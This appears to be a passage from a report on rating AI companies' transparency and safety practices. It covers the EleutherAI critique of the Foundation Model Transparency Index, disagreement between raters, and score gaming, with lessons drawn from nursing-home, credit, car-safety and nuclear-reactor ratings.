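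Each item also needs a pass mark. Until the 2025 edition, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues saw no use in descriptions as broad as "text generation", so they now require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose the point. A pass mark also hides differences below it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI21 Labs described in general terms the kind of people who produce most of the text on the internet. The company got no point on the item about who created its data, the same score as a company that said nothing.

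A checklist with equal weights still reflects its author's values, because the number of items on a subject acts as a weight. In the 2025 index, a company gets three points for disclosing its energy, carbon and water use, but only one for publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers.

How a checklist scores items that don't apply to a developer can change the results a great deal. In 2024, the 14 developers averaged 50% on items about data labour, meaning the people who write or label training data. Three of them had earned points by saying that they used no outside workers. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the average without those three was 36%. Both averages are correct, but the higher one reflects how much the public knows about data labour at all 14 developers, while the lower one excludes the three that had little to disclose.

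### EleutherAI's critique

The transparency index launched in October 2023. Within weeks, EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a detailed critique by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert and three co-authors that challenged the index's neutrality. They argued that the index claimed to measure transparency but measured how well a company documents a commercial product.

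The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model from the open research collaboration BigScience. Anyone can download BLOOM-Z, and its makers had published papers on how they built it. The index gave it 53 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 48, although OpenAI had withheld the model's size, training data and training method, as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* points out. The critics thought an index written from a researcher's point of view would give GPT-4 zero.

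The critics blamed the narrow gap partly on items that make sense only for a company running a service, which can ban users, hear their appeals and tell them they are talking to an AI. A research project releases a model once, under a licence, and has no customers to ban. BLOOM-Z lost points for not stating which users and behaviours it permitted, although the critics said its licence covers this. By their count, it wrongly lost at least seven points in this way.

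Other items asked how many people the model affected and what share of its applications belonged to each sector of the economy. It is hard to track what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, and the critics thought that secretly monitoring users would be a massive breach of trust. In total, the critics identified more than ten items that couldn't apply to BLOOM-Z or to any similar research model.

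The critics also accused the scorers of missing published documents. BLOOM-Z got no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, but the answer was in a paper that its documentation linked to. The critics said the scorers had missed published details about its data in the same way.

EleutherAI objected that the index gave very little credit for releasing a model and its data. The index's creators replied that a developer could score on six items by making its model's weights available for download. But GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. That left one point that only an open release could earn, plus two for access to the training data, so EleutherAI concluded that the two questions it considered most fundamental were worth 3 points out of 100.

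A developer could earn separate points for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them. The critics argued that these were levels of a single answer, and that scoring them separately gave limitations extra weight without a stated justification. They also objected to counting essays on possible harms as transparency, arguing that a gun company doesn't become more open about its guns by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries.

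The critics rescored BLOOM-Z themselves and gave it 85%. They disclosed an interest in the result, since all four had worked on the project or belonged to institutions that took part. An earlier version of the critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), had given 87%. That version also overlooked the point for releasing weights, a mistake EleutherAI later acknowledged.

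The inapplicable items can explain only part of the 32-point difference between 53 and 85, even if ten items didn't apply and BLOOM-Z had scored zero on all of them.

| Rule for the ten items | BLOOM-Z | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 53 of 100 (53%) | 5 points |
| Leave them out | 53 of 90 (59%) | 11 points |
| Count them as passes | 63 of 100 (63%) | 15 points |

Even under the most generous rule, BLOOM-Z scores 22 points below the critics' figure. Most of the dispute must therefore have been about what the scorers had read and what they accepted as an answer, which are measurement problems more than signs of bias in the list.

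Deciding when to excuse a developer from an item still involves values. If a developer stores no user data, it seems unfair to mark it down for having no policy on selling the data. But a developer that releases its weights can't see whether someone is using its model to write malware. A rater who cares about openness could excuse it from an item on monitoring misuse, while one who cares about safety might still give it a zero, because the misuse would go undetected whatever the reason.

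### How the index's authors responded

The authors gave their critics a similar answer about user data, saying they would award the points if a developer disclosed that it didn't store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might hold against them. The authors could reply that when a developer says nothing about selling data, readers can't tell whether it does. BLOOM-Z's makers considered the answer obvious, but they knew the project far better than most readers.

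The published paper also explains that its authors included BLOOM-Z because they wanted to track Hugging Face, the company that hosted the BigScience project, over time. The critics found this misleading, because only four of the BLOOM-Z paper's 19 authors had worked for Hugging Face. The focus on Hugging Face also affected who could correct mistakes. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that all ten developers responded to their draft scores and that eight contested some of them. But Hugging Face may not have known everything its collaborators had documented.

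Open developers also did not score badly overall. In 2023, they averaged 53% on items about the resources behind a model, compared with 9% for closed developers, and 49% on items about its use, compared with 43%. EleutherAI argued that open developers led despite the list's bias against them because they were so much more transparent. The scores can't show whether the list was biased, because open developers could lead on an unbiased list, or on a biased one if they were transparent enough to overcome the bias.

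The 2024 edition provides a better test because it kept the same 100 items but changed how the researchers gathered information. Instead of searching the web, where they conceded they might have missed things, they asked each developer to report on itself. StarCoder, which the open collaboration BigCode built with Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, scored highest with 85 points, including all 32 for the resources behind the model. It beat BLOOM-Z by seven points out of seven on risks, six out of seven on computing power and four out of five on usage policy.

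StarCoder's score of 85 shows that an open research project can top a list that the critics considered suited to commercial services. It also supports their complaint that a score could depend heavily on whether someone had set out the facts in the form the raters wanted. It doesn't confirm their rescoring of BLOOM-Z, which also came to 85, because StarCoder is a different model. StarCoder gained nothing on the items about a model's impact, which open developers are least able to answer.

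Wan and colleagues then rewrote most of the list for 2025, and 55 of its items were entirely new. They attribute the revisions to lessons from earlier editions, including conversations with companies, and to changes in the industry. The table compares the 2025 list with the main objections from 2023.

| Objection in 2023 | The 2025 edition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers missed published papers | Companies can report on themselves, but the team searches for some that don't | Partly |
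| The list treats research projects as services | Only companies are eligible | By exclusion |
| Developers who rent computers may not know their energy use | They earn the point if they say so and name the supplier | Yes |
| Open developers can't count their users | Some items cover only channels for which the developer has usage data | Partly |
| Several items repeat one question | Items on risks, limitations and trustworthiness are merged, but reproducing a test is still a separate item | Partly |
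| A developer with no government inquiries to report gets zero | There is no item on government inquiries | Yes |
| Readers can't see how far companies' replies changed the scores | The paper gives the average gain | Yes |
| No reliable detector for AI-written text exists | The item on detection remains | No |
| Releasing weights and data earns 3 points | It earns 2 directly, one for open weights and one for outside access to the data | No |

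The critics' objection that developers would exaggerate their detectors' abilities in order to earn the point was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI evidently earned it by admitting failure. Its score rose by one point in 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its text detector for inaccuracy and couldn't detect GPT-4's writing.

The new edition is also clearer about what it measures. EleutherAI had said that the list really evaluated companies as service providers, and that it would be extremely useful to customers if presented that way. Wan and colleagues now present the index as a measure of AI companies, with new items on the companies' organisation charts, product plans and oversight bodies.

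Better wording can't resolve the disagreement about open weights. The five companies that released the weights of their flagship models averaged 50 points in 2025, while the other eight averaged 35. But the five ranged from Alibaba's 26 to IBM's 95, so a company can release its model and still reveal little about how it built it. This supports the authors' view that open weights are only one part of transparency. EleutherAI would answer that without the weights and data, readers have to take many of a company's claims on trust. How many points a company should earn for letting others check its claims depends on who wants to check them, since this matters much more to a university laboratory than to a business choosing a chatbot.

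### How weights can reverse a ranking

In the earlier example, developer P beat developer Q under any weights because it met every item that Q met and one more. Most real comparisons are less one-sided. Suppose developer A scores 80 on disclosure and 40 on testing, while developer B scores 50 on disclosure and 65 on testing.

| Weight on disclosure | Weight on testing | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
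| 40% | 60% | 56 | 59 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins if testing counts for 60%. To find where they swap places, let w be the weight on disclosure and set the two totals equal:

80w + 40(1 − w) = 50w + 65(1 − w).

The scores tie at w = 5/11, or about 45%, and A leads whenever disclosure has more weight than that. Equal weights put disclosure at 50%, so lowering its weight by just five percentage points would reverse the result.

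A checklist author can make this choice without mentioning weights. If a checklist has 40 disclosure items and 60 testing items, all weighted equally, A earns 32 + 24 = 56 points and B earns 20 + 39 = 59. Splitting a few disclosure items in two could give A the higher score again.

A rater might also decide that no score for disclosure can make up for poor testing, and so set one of Scriven's bars for the testing score. A fails and B passes if the bar is 50, but both fail if it is 70.

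### Why raters of the same companies disagree

Research on older ratings suggests that weights are not the main source of disagreement, though the example makes them appear to be. Investment firms buy scores for companies' environmental, social and governance records. In 2022, the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon published a comparison of six agencies that produce these scores. The agencies' ratings of the same companies had an average correlation of only 0.54. The economists sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories, then estimated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources.

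| Source | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

If AI ratings resemble these ratings of firms, letting readers adjust the weights would remove little of the disagreement. Differences in measurement can also reflect different assumptions, not just factual errors. An agency that uses lawsuits to measure how a firm treats its workers assumes that mistreated workers will probably sue, which may be untrue where courts are slow or unions weak. The economists also found that an agency that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. An analyst's overall impression of a firm may therefore have influenced scores that were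 supposed to be separate.

AI raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. The table includes AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, whose scores appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Rating | What it covers | Date | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks | Before February 2026 | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | Last updated September 2025 | 5% | 20% |
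| AI Safety Index, one domain | Safety frameworks | Evidence to June 2026 | C- | C |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Six domains | Evidence to June 2026 | D+ | C |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, so only the order of Meta and Google DeepMind is comparable. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, and the others put Google DeepMind ahead.

SaferAI's researchers say the difference arises because the other raters also consider material outside the frameworks, such as safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. They found that Meta made more explicit commitments to work out how its models could cause harm and to monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on wording that allowed it to do nothing.

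This plausibly explains AI Lab Watch's scores and the overall grades in the AI Safety Index. It explains the index's grades on safety frameworks less well, because the Future of Life Institute's panel drew on SaferAI's own indicators and evidence but still preferred Google DeepMind.

Timing may explain some of this. The institute's evidence extends several months past SaferAI's, and it credits Google DeepMind with an updated framework that covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The panel also credited some companies for things outside their frameworks, such as having a safety team, so it may have assessed more than its stated scope.

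Different weights alone could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, because their scores are so close. Meta leads in three of SaferAI's four dimensions, but Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% in risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If a rater gave risk treatment 40% of the total instead of SaferAI's 25%, and the other three dimensions 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead overall by 21.8% to 21%. The panel had no fixed weights, so a reviewer who cared most about safeguards could have ranked Google DeepMind higher without disputing any of SaferAI's scores, but nobody outside the panel can tell whether this happened.

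### The case for declaring value choices

Checklist supporters only have to claim that people can see and dispute the author's choices, not that the lists are neutral. Stanford CRFM, for instance, discusses the shortcomings of its choices of developers, indicators and scoring in the paper that introduced its Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The dispute over BLOOM-Z shows how this can work. Lambert and his colleagues could go through the published scores one by one, name the items they rejected and calculate their own total. The scorers could respond by pointing to the items that rewarded open weights, and the critics then corrected an error. They could hardly have done this if a panel had given only a letter grade without explanation.

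But authors can declare their choices incompletely. Counting all 100 items equally can make the index look unweighted, even though subjects with more items count for more. EleutherAI complained that the 2023 paper never discussed the effect of splitting one question into several. SaferAI publishes its weights, but readers can't easily tell why it chose them.

Declaring the choices also does little for people who see only the total, including most people who read a headline about a ranking. A rater could help them by publishing the range of weights over which each ranking holds. For developers A and B, the rater could state in one sentence beside the scores that B is ahead for anyone who thinks testing deserves more than about 55% of the total.

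## How each kind of score is gamed

When customers or regulators act on a score, companies have a reason to raise it even if doing so doesn't make them safer. They can try to raise a checklist score by working on the listed items or changing what they report about them, and a panel's score by influencing the judges.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and three responses

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). British economists had found a fairly steady relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, but that relationship broke down in the early 1970s, after the authorities began to rely on it. Goodhart concluded that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more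 popular version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, he thought the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was that police recorded fewer crimes or classed them as less serious.

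Goodhart claims that an indicator stops being a reliable guide, which can happen without any dishonesty. Campbell adds that the activity being measured can get worse. Both describe tendencies, so a rater can't use either to predict how much companies will game a particular score.

Companies can respond to a score in three ways. The fictional developer Q lost a checklist point because it published its outside testers' findings three weeks after release. Q could make a real improvement by delaying its next release until the summary of findings is ready. It could instead cut testing from six weeks to three so that the testers finish sooner, which would improve only what the checklist counts and make Q's users less safe, as Campbell would have feared. Or it could resort to empty reporting by publishing two vague sentences on release day and calling them a summary. Each response would raise Q's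 score to four out of four.

Some improvements in scores are real. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit that found large gaps between demographic groups in the accuracy of face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A follow-up a year later found that all three companies had narrowed them considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had in the first audit. The auditors measured the systems' errors directly, so a company couldn't have raised its score with paperwork, though it might have tuned its system to the kind of photographs in the test.

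### The transparency index from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is harder to interpret because its method changed at the same time as the companies' behavior. The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators. Changes in which companies were scored explain little of this rise, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The bigger change was that companies wrote their own reports in 2024. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which earned them 14.2 points.

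Without those points, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, or seven points above the 2023 mean. Some of that increase probably came from facts that were public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed. Some may also have come from documents that companies published between the editions.

The 14 points reflect a change in conduct, because the public learned things that companies had kept to themselves. AI21 Labs and Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models for the first time. But many of the disclosures took little effort. The largest group concerned data labour, mostly because several companies clarified that they used none. Companies also tended to do the easiest things on a topic. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five got the point for evaluating unintentional harm and four for evaluating intentional harm.

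AI21 Labs gained 50 points, more than anyone else, for the same model that the researchers had scored in 2023. Its score tripled because the company had become much more open about the model, so the increase would mislead anyone who read the index as a safety rating.

The invitation to write a report probably contributed more to the rise than the pressure of a published score. The six developers new to the index averaged 57.5, only one point less than the eight that the researchers had scored before. If pressure had caused the rise, the newcomers should have lagged behind, as Amazon and Kairos did in the face-recognition audit. This evidence is fairly weak because the newcomers had all volunteered and could have studied the published list.

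In 2025, the mean fell by 17 points, to about 41. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented this as a decline in disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also called it a plunge but cautioned that the criteria had changed. The change in which companies were scored also had a large effect, which can be calculated from the published scores.

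| Step | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Leave out the five without a 2025 score | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Use the 2025 scores of the remaining nine | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points come from the change in companies. The five that left averaged 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

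The other six points reflect both changes in what companies did and changes in how they were scored. Wan and colleagues used a stricter and largely rewritten list, and they had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average score fell only from 56 to 54 despite the stricter list, but individual scores spread further apart. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

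Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral may also hide a real decline in openness, because refusing to write a report makes a company less open. Mistral lost 37 points, partly because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

Comparing a company's answers to the same question from year to year gives the clearest signs of worse conduct. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of chips used for its 2024 model, but only the type for its 2025 model. AI21 Labs stopped giving the energy and emissions figures it had provided a year earlier, so some of the 2024 gains lasted only one edition.

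The rise in IBM's score shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has improved its conduct or only its answers. Almost every IBM disclosure in 2025 copied the format of the researchers' sample answer. IBM also disclosed a lot, including an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build, but the scorers had no invoices or test logs to check companies' disclosures against. On risk testing, Wan and colleagues quote a passage from IBM's report that gives results for Granite 3.0, although they were scoring Granite 3.3. IBM may have given newer results elsewhere, but an answer can evidently look right while describing an older model.

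A similar doubt applies to security. When Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, most companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The companies may have become more open about their security without improving it. EleutherAI feared this when it complained that the index rewarded documentation.

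### What US nursing homes reported about themselves

The American government has dealt with scores that depend on self-reported facts for much longer. In 2008, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, began rating them from one to five stars. State inspectors determined a home's starting number. The home could then gain one star for high staffing and another for good results on quality measures, such as how many residents had pressure sores. For years, homes supplied the staffing and quality data themselves, so a home that inspectors considered average could reach five stars based partly on data it reported itself.

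In *Medicare Star Ratings Allow Nursing Homes to Game the System* (2014), Katie Thomas of the New York Times reported that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars rose from 37% in 2009 to nearly half by 2013. She also found that, of more than 50 homes on a federal watch list for poor care, nearly two-thirds had four or five stars for staffing and for quality.

CMS later required nursing homes to submit payroll records of staff hours and began using them for the ratings in 2018. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the payroll records with the homes' earlier reports. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing in the payroll records, and the average drop was 12%.

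Much of this gap could exist without anyone lying. The old reports covered only the two weeks before a home's inspection, and a 2019 analysis of payroll data by Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found that homes really did bring in more staff around inspections, and that staffing fell again afterwards. These homes had improved only what the agency counted, and only during the period it covered. Inspections are unannounced but happen about once a year, so homes can guess roughly when to expect them.

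Self-reported quality had a more serious problem, because nursing homes left out many injuries. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) used hospital bills to identify about 150,000 falls in which nursing-home residents suffered major injuries, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5% of them. A home that failed to report its residents' falls would look safer than one that reported them honestly.

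Gaming can also harm the people a rating is meant to protect. CMS scores nursing homes on how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous for people with dementia, but the score leaves out residents with schizophrenia. In 2021, the New York Times reported that one in nine residents had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with about one in 150 people in the general population. Some of the difference is real, since people with severe mental illness often need residential care. But a false diagnosis removes a drugged resident from the score and can mislead any doctor who later reads the resident's records.

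CMS responded in 2015 by making high quality ratings harder to get, and the share of homes with four or five stars for quality fell from about 80% to about half. This spread out the homes' ratings but didn't make their data more accurate. After CMS switched to payroll records, it gave the lowest staffing rating to about 1,400 homes that had too many days without a registered nurse or couldn't support their figures. In 2023, it announced audits of schizophrenia diagnoses, with lower ratings for homes that had recorded them wrongly. Staffing is now much harder to misreport than falls, because a home has to pay its staff and keep records of the payments.

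### Credit ratings and influence on the judge

Giving judges more discretion doesn't prevent gaming, because a company can try to influence the judges. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how costly this can be. Banks packaged loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them to investors in slices. Losses hit the lowest slices first, so the top slice was the safest and usually had the highest rating, AAA. A larger AAA slice made a deal more profitable for the bank. Rating agencies used a model to calculate how large that slice could safely be, but their analysts could allow a different size.

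John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined these departures in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), using 916 CDOs and one leading agency's ratings. The analysts mostly adjusted upwards. On average, the AAA slice they allowed exceeded the model's by about 12% of the whole deal, or $120 million on a $1 billion CDO.

Griffin and Tang found that strengths the model ignored explained little of the adjustments, although such strengths could in principle justify an analyst's adjustment. The clearest pattern was that deals with a small AAA slice according to the model got the largest adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, whereas they should have held up at least as well as the others if the analysts had recognised hidden strengths.

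The agency was lenient in a second way. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA slices met only its standard for AA, one grade lower. Accounting for both kinds of leniency, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA slice had only the protection needed for a BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy.

Strict use of the model wouldn't have saved investors, since the agencies' models badly underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. The study is better evidence that discretion made a poor model worse. It also covers only one agency and one type of product, so it doesn't show that judges usually do this.

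The agencies had an obvious reason to be generous, because the bank that arranged a CDO chose which agencies would rate it and paid their fees. An agency that insisted on a small AAA slice could lose the work to a rival. Griffin and Tang couldn't observe the analysts' motives, but an earlier change in who paid for ratings provides a rough test. Moody's began to charge bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's during those years. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose to about Moody's level.

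### Who funds and chooses AI raters

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, relies on donations, not fees from the companies it grades. Its best-known donors include Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. Musk later founded xAI, which got an F in the 2026 index, so his donation evidently didn't secure the company a good grade.

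WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes the index as a "third-party review". The institute is separate from the companies, but it campaigns for stricter control of AI, and low grades help its case. Its staff choose the companies and reviewers and gather the evidence. There is no sign that they have pressed reviewers to mark companies down, but they could get low grades just by inviting reviewers who already think the companies are reckless. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't test whether its choice of reviewers affected the results.

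SaferAI has a different conflict of interest. It discloses that it helped write G42's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ranks that framework third of twelve, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The score could reflect favouritism, but SaferAI's advice could have raised it even if the raters were fair. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the ratings. A company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally write the kind of policy that SaferAI rewards. The advice might also make the policy better.

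A sceptic has most reason to check G42's score for governance. It was 38%, almost twice the median, while G42's scores in the other three dimensions were close to the median. With a median governance score, G42's total would have been about 20%, level with Google DeepMind's. Everyone who reviewed the scores was an author of the study, so an outsider could usefully rescore G42's governance from the published quotations. In future editions, SaferAI could ask somebody else to score companies it has advised.

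The transparency index also discloses its authors' ties to industry in detail. Percy Liang, for instance, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open models. Such a tie could influence the choice of indicators more easily than the scoring, because other companies would likely notice if a yes/no rule were applied more leniently to one of them. But there is little sign of such influence, since a company gets only one point out of 100 for releasing its model's weights.

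### Comparing the remedies

Changing the items regularly makes it harder for companies to prepare for them, and it lets a rater raise the standard once most companies meet it. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, revises its tests for this reason. But changing the items also makes scores harder to compare across years. In the 2025 transparency index, nobody can say how much of the change in a company's score comes from the new items. A rater could avoid this by keeping a core of unchanged items, or by scoring every company on both lists in the year of the change. The nine indicators that stayed the same in 2025 are too few for a reliable core, since one changed answer moves a company's score on them by 11 percentage points.

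Keeping items secret works better for testing models than for rating companies. MLCommons, for example, can keep some of its AILuminate prompts private so that developers can't train their chatbots on them. But a company can't fairly lose points for not disclosing something nobody told it to disclose.

Audited data are the best remedy for false reporting. Raters could check a developer's energy use against its electricity bills, or the length of its outside testing against the testers' access logs. But it matters who hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a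 factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

Unannounced checks are useful against companies that behave well only when they expect a visit. The nursing home case shows that the timing must be hard to predict. Payroll records solved the problem more thoroughly because they cover every day of the year. A rater can easily buy ordinary access to a released AI model and test it without telling the developer, but checking the developer's internal practices without warning would require legal powers or a contract that allows it.

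Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy but may do little on its own. Investors could easily find out that banks paid the rating agencies, but still relied on the ratings. Disclosure can even backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Keeping a conflicted rater from rating the company concerned is safer.

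Publishing the reasons for a score helps most against influence on judges. If the agency had printed its model's result beside each CDO rating and explained the difference, investors could have seen how often the analysts were generous and asked why. Published reasons help much less against false reporting, because a judge can carefully explain a score that is based on a false fact. They can also help companies game the next score. SaferAI publishes advice for each company on how to improve on every criterion and keeps its method fixed, so a company could raise its score by adopting the recommended wording. A rater would have to look beyond the framework to find out whether the company had also changed what it does.

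## How schools, banks, reactors and cars are rated

Raters in older fields have had decades to learn how measurement and judgement each fail, and most now combine the two. A new car's star rating depends mostly on crash tests and other measurements, while an English school's grades depend mostly on inspectors' judgement. American regulators of nuclear reactors and banks rely heavily on both.

### Cars: a minimum score in every stage

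Euro NCAP gives new cars a rating of up to five stars to inform European buyers. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the rating into four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving covers technology that keeps the driver attentive and within the speed limit. Crash Avoidance covers features such as automatic braking, Crash Protection covers injuries, and Post-Crash Safety covers how easily rescuers can reach and free people.

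To earn five stars, a car must reach a minimum score in each stage as well as a high average. The table applies the 2026 minimums to two invented cars.

| Stage | Minimum for five stars | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60 | 90 | 62 |
| Crash Avoidance | 70 | 92 | 71 |
| Crash Protection | 80 | 90 | 81 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| Average | | 87.75 | 73.5 |
| Stars | | 4 | 5 |

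Car A loses a star for falling short by a point or less, since Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down and would treat 79.9 as 79. In the last stage, 40 of the points are for rescue information, mainly sheets that help firefighters work on the car safely. A car that protects its passengers better than car B could therefore get fewer stars because of its rescue sheets.

Euro NCAP weights the stages (20%, 20%, 50% and 10%) only to rank cars for its annual "Best in Class" list. Car A has a weighted score of 89.3 and car B has 75.1. Euro NCAP thus uses separate rules for grading and ranking, the two tasks that Scriven distinguishes.

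Among the first three stages, a new rule lets a car use up to five surplus points from one stage to make up for a shortfall in the next. A car with 77 for Crash Protection and 75 for Crash Avoidance could move three points from Crash Avoidance to raise its Crash Protection score to 80. Car A can't do this because the rule excludes Post-Crash Safety. Euro NCAP says it created the rule mainly to make the ratings more mathematically stable.

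Other rules, called backstops, prevent a good stage score from hiding a serious fault. If Euro NCAP colours the driver's chest red, meaning that a crash test showed a high risk of injury there, the car can't get more than four stars. A car must also earn at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists in an impact before it can earn any for avoiding frontal collisions with them. Otherwise a manufacturer might rely on automatic braking to make up for a dangerous bonnet.

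Judgement plays a small part in Euro NCAP's car ratings, but it can be decisive. Testers drive the cars on ordinary roads and note false alarms and aggressive steering corrections. If they find a car's behaviour unacceptable, Euro NCAP can withhold its star rating, although it does this only in extraordinary cases and contacts the manufacturer first. Without this check, a manufacturer could design a car that does well on the test track but whose automatic braking triggers so readily in traffic that drivers switch it off.

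Euro NCAP also raises its standards regularly. The minimums for the first two stages start lower in 2026 as a "soft landing". Both rise in 2027, and the Safe Driving minimum rises again in 2028. A car that scored exactly the 2026 minimums (60, 70, 80 and 80) would get five stars in 2026, four in 2027 and three in 2028. The tests also change over longer periods. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005, but when Euro NCAP tested the ageing model again in 2017, the car got none.

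Buyers therefore need to know the year of a rating as well as the number of stars. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, a rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, so a car rated five stars in 2026 could be sold beside an equally good car rated three stars in 2028. The AILuminate grades for chatbots have a similar problem, but their cut-offs depend on how other models perform, whereas car manufacturers can look up future minimums.

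### Reactors: colours that decide the response

In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved towards quantitative measures by replacing its old reactor ratings with the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines performance indicators with inspectors' findings. It made the change because people considered the old ratings inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

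Plant operators supply the data for the indicators every quarter. The NRC's *PI Summary* lists 17 indicators, including the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Fixed thresholds determine the colour each one gets, from Green (best) through White and Yellow to Red. For some indicators, the NRC never set thresholds for the worse colours because it couldn't tie them directly to risk data.

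Inspectors' findings get the same four colours, but assigning them takes more judgement. For many equipment faults, NRC analysts estimate how much the fault increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The thresholds have traditionally been one in a million for White, one in 100,000 for Yellow and one in 10,000 for Red. The estimate comes from a model of the plant, and an operator can dispute the model's assumptions.

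A table called the Action Matrix then turns the colours into a response. The version below simplifies NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A wider inspection |
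| 4 | Several Yellow results, or one Red | A broad inspection and a formal improvement plan |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public | An order to shut down |

The NRC uses a fixed rule to place plants in the first four columns, but uses judgement for the fifth. One of its examples of a reason to place a plant in Column 5 is losing confidence in the operator's ability to run it as its designers intended.

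Poor results also lead to assessments of safety culture, the attitudes and habits that affect how staff deal with danger. In Column 3, the operator must determine whether a weak safety culture contributed to its problems. In Column 4, the NRC expects the operator to commission a third-party assessment, and either makes its own or validates the third party's.

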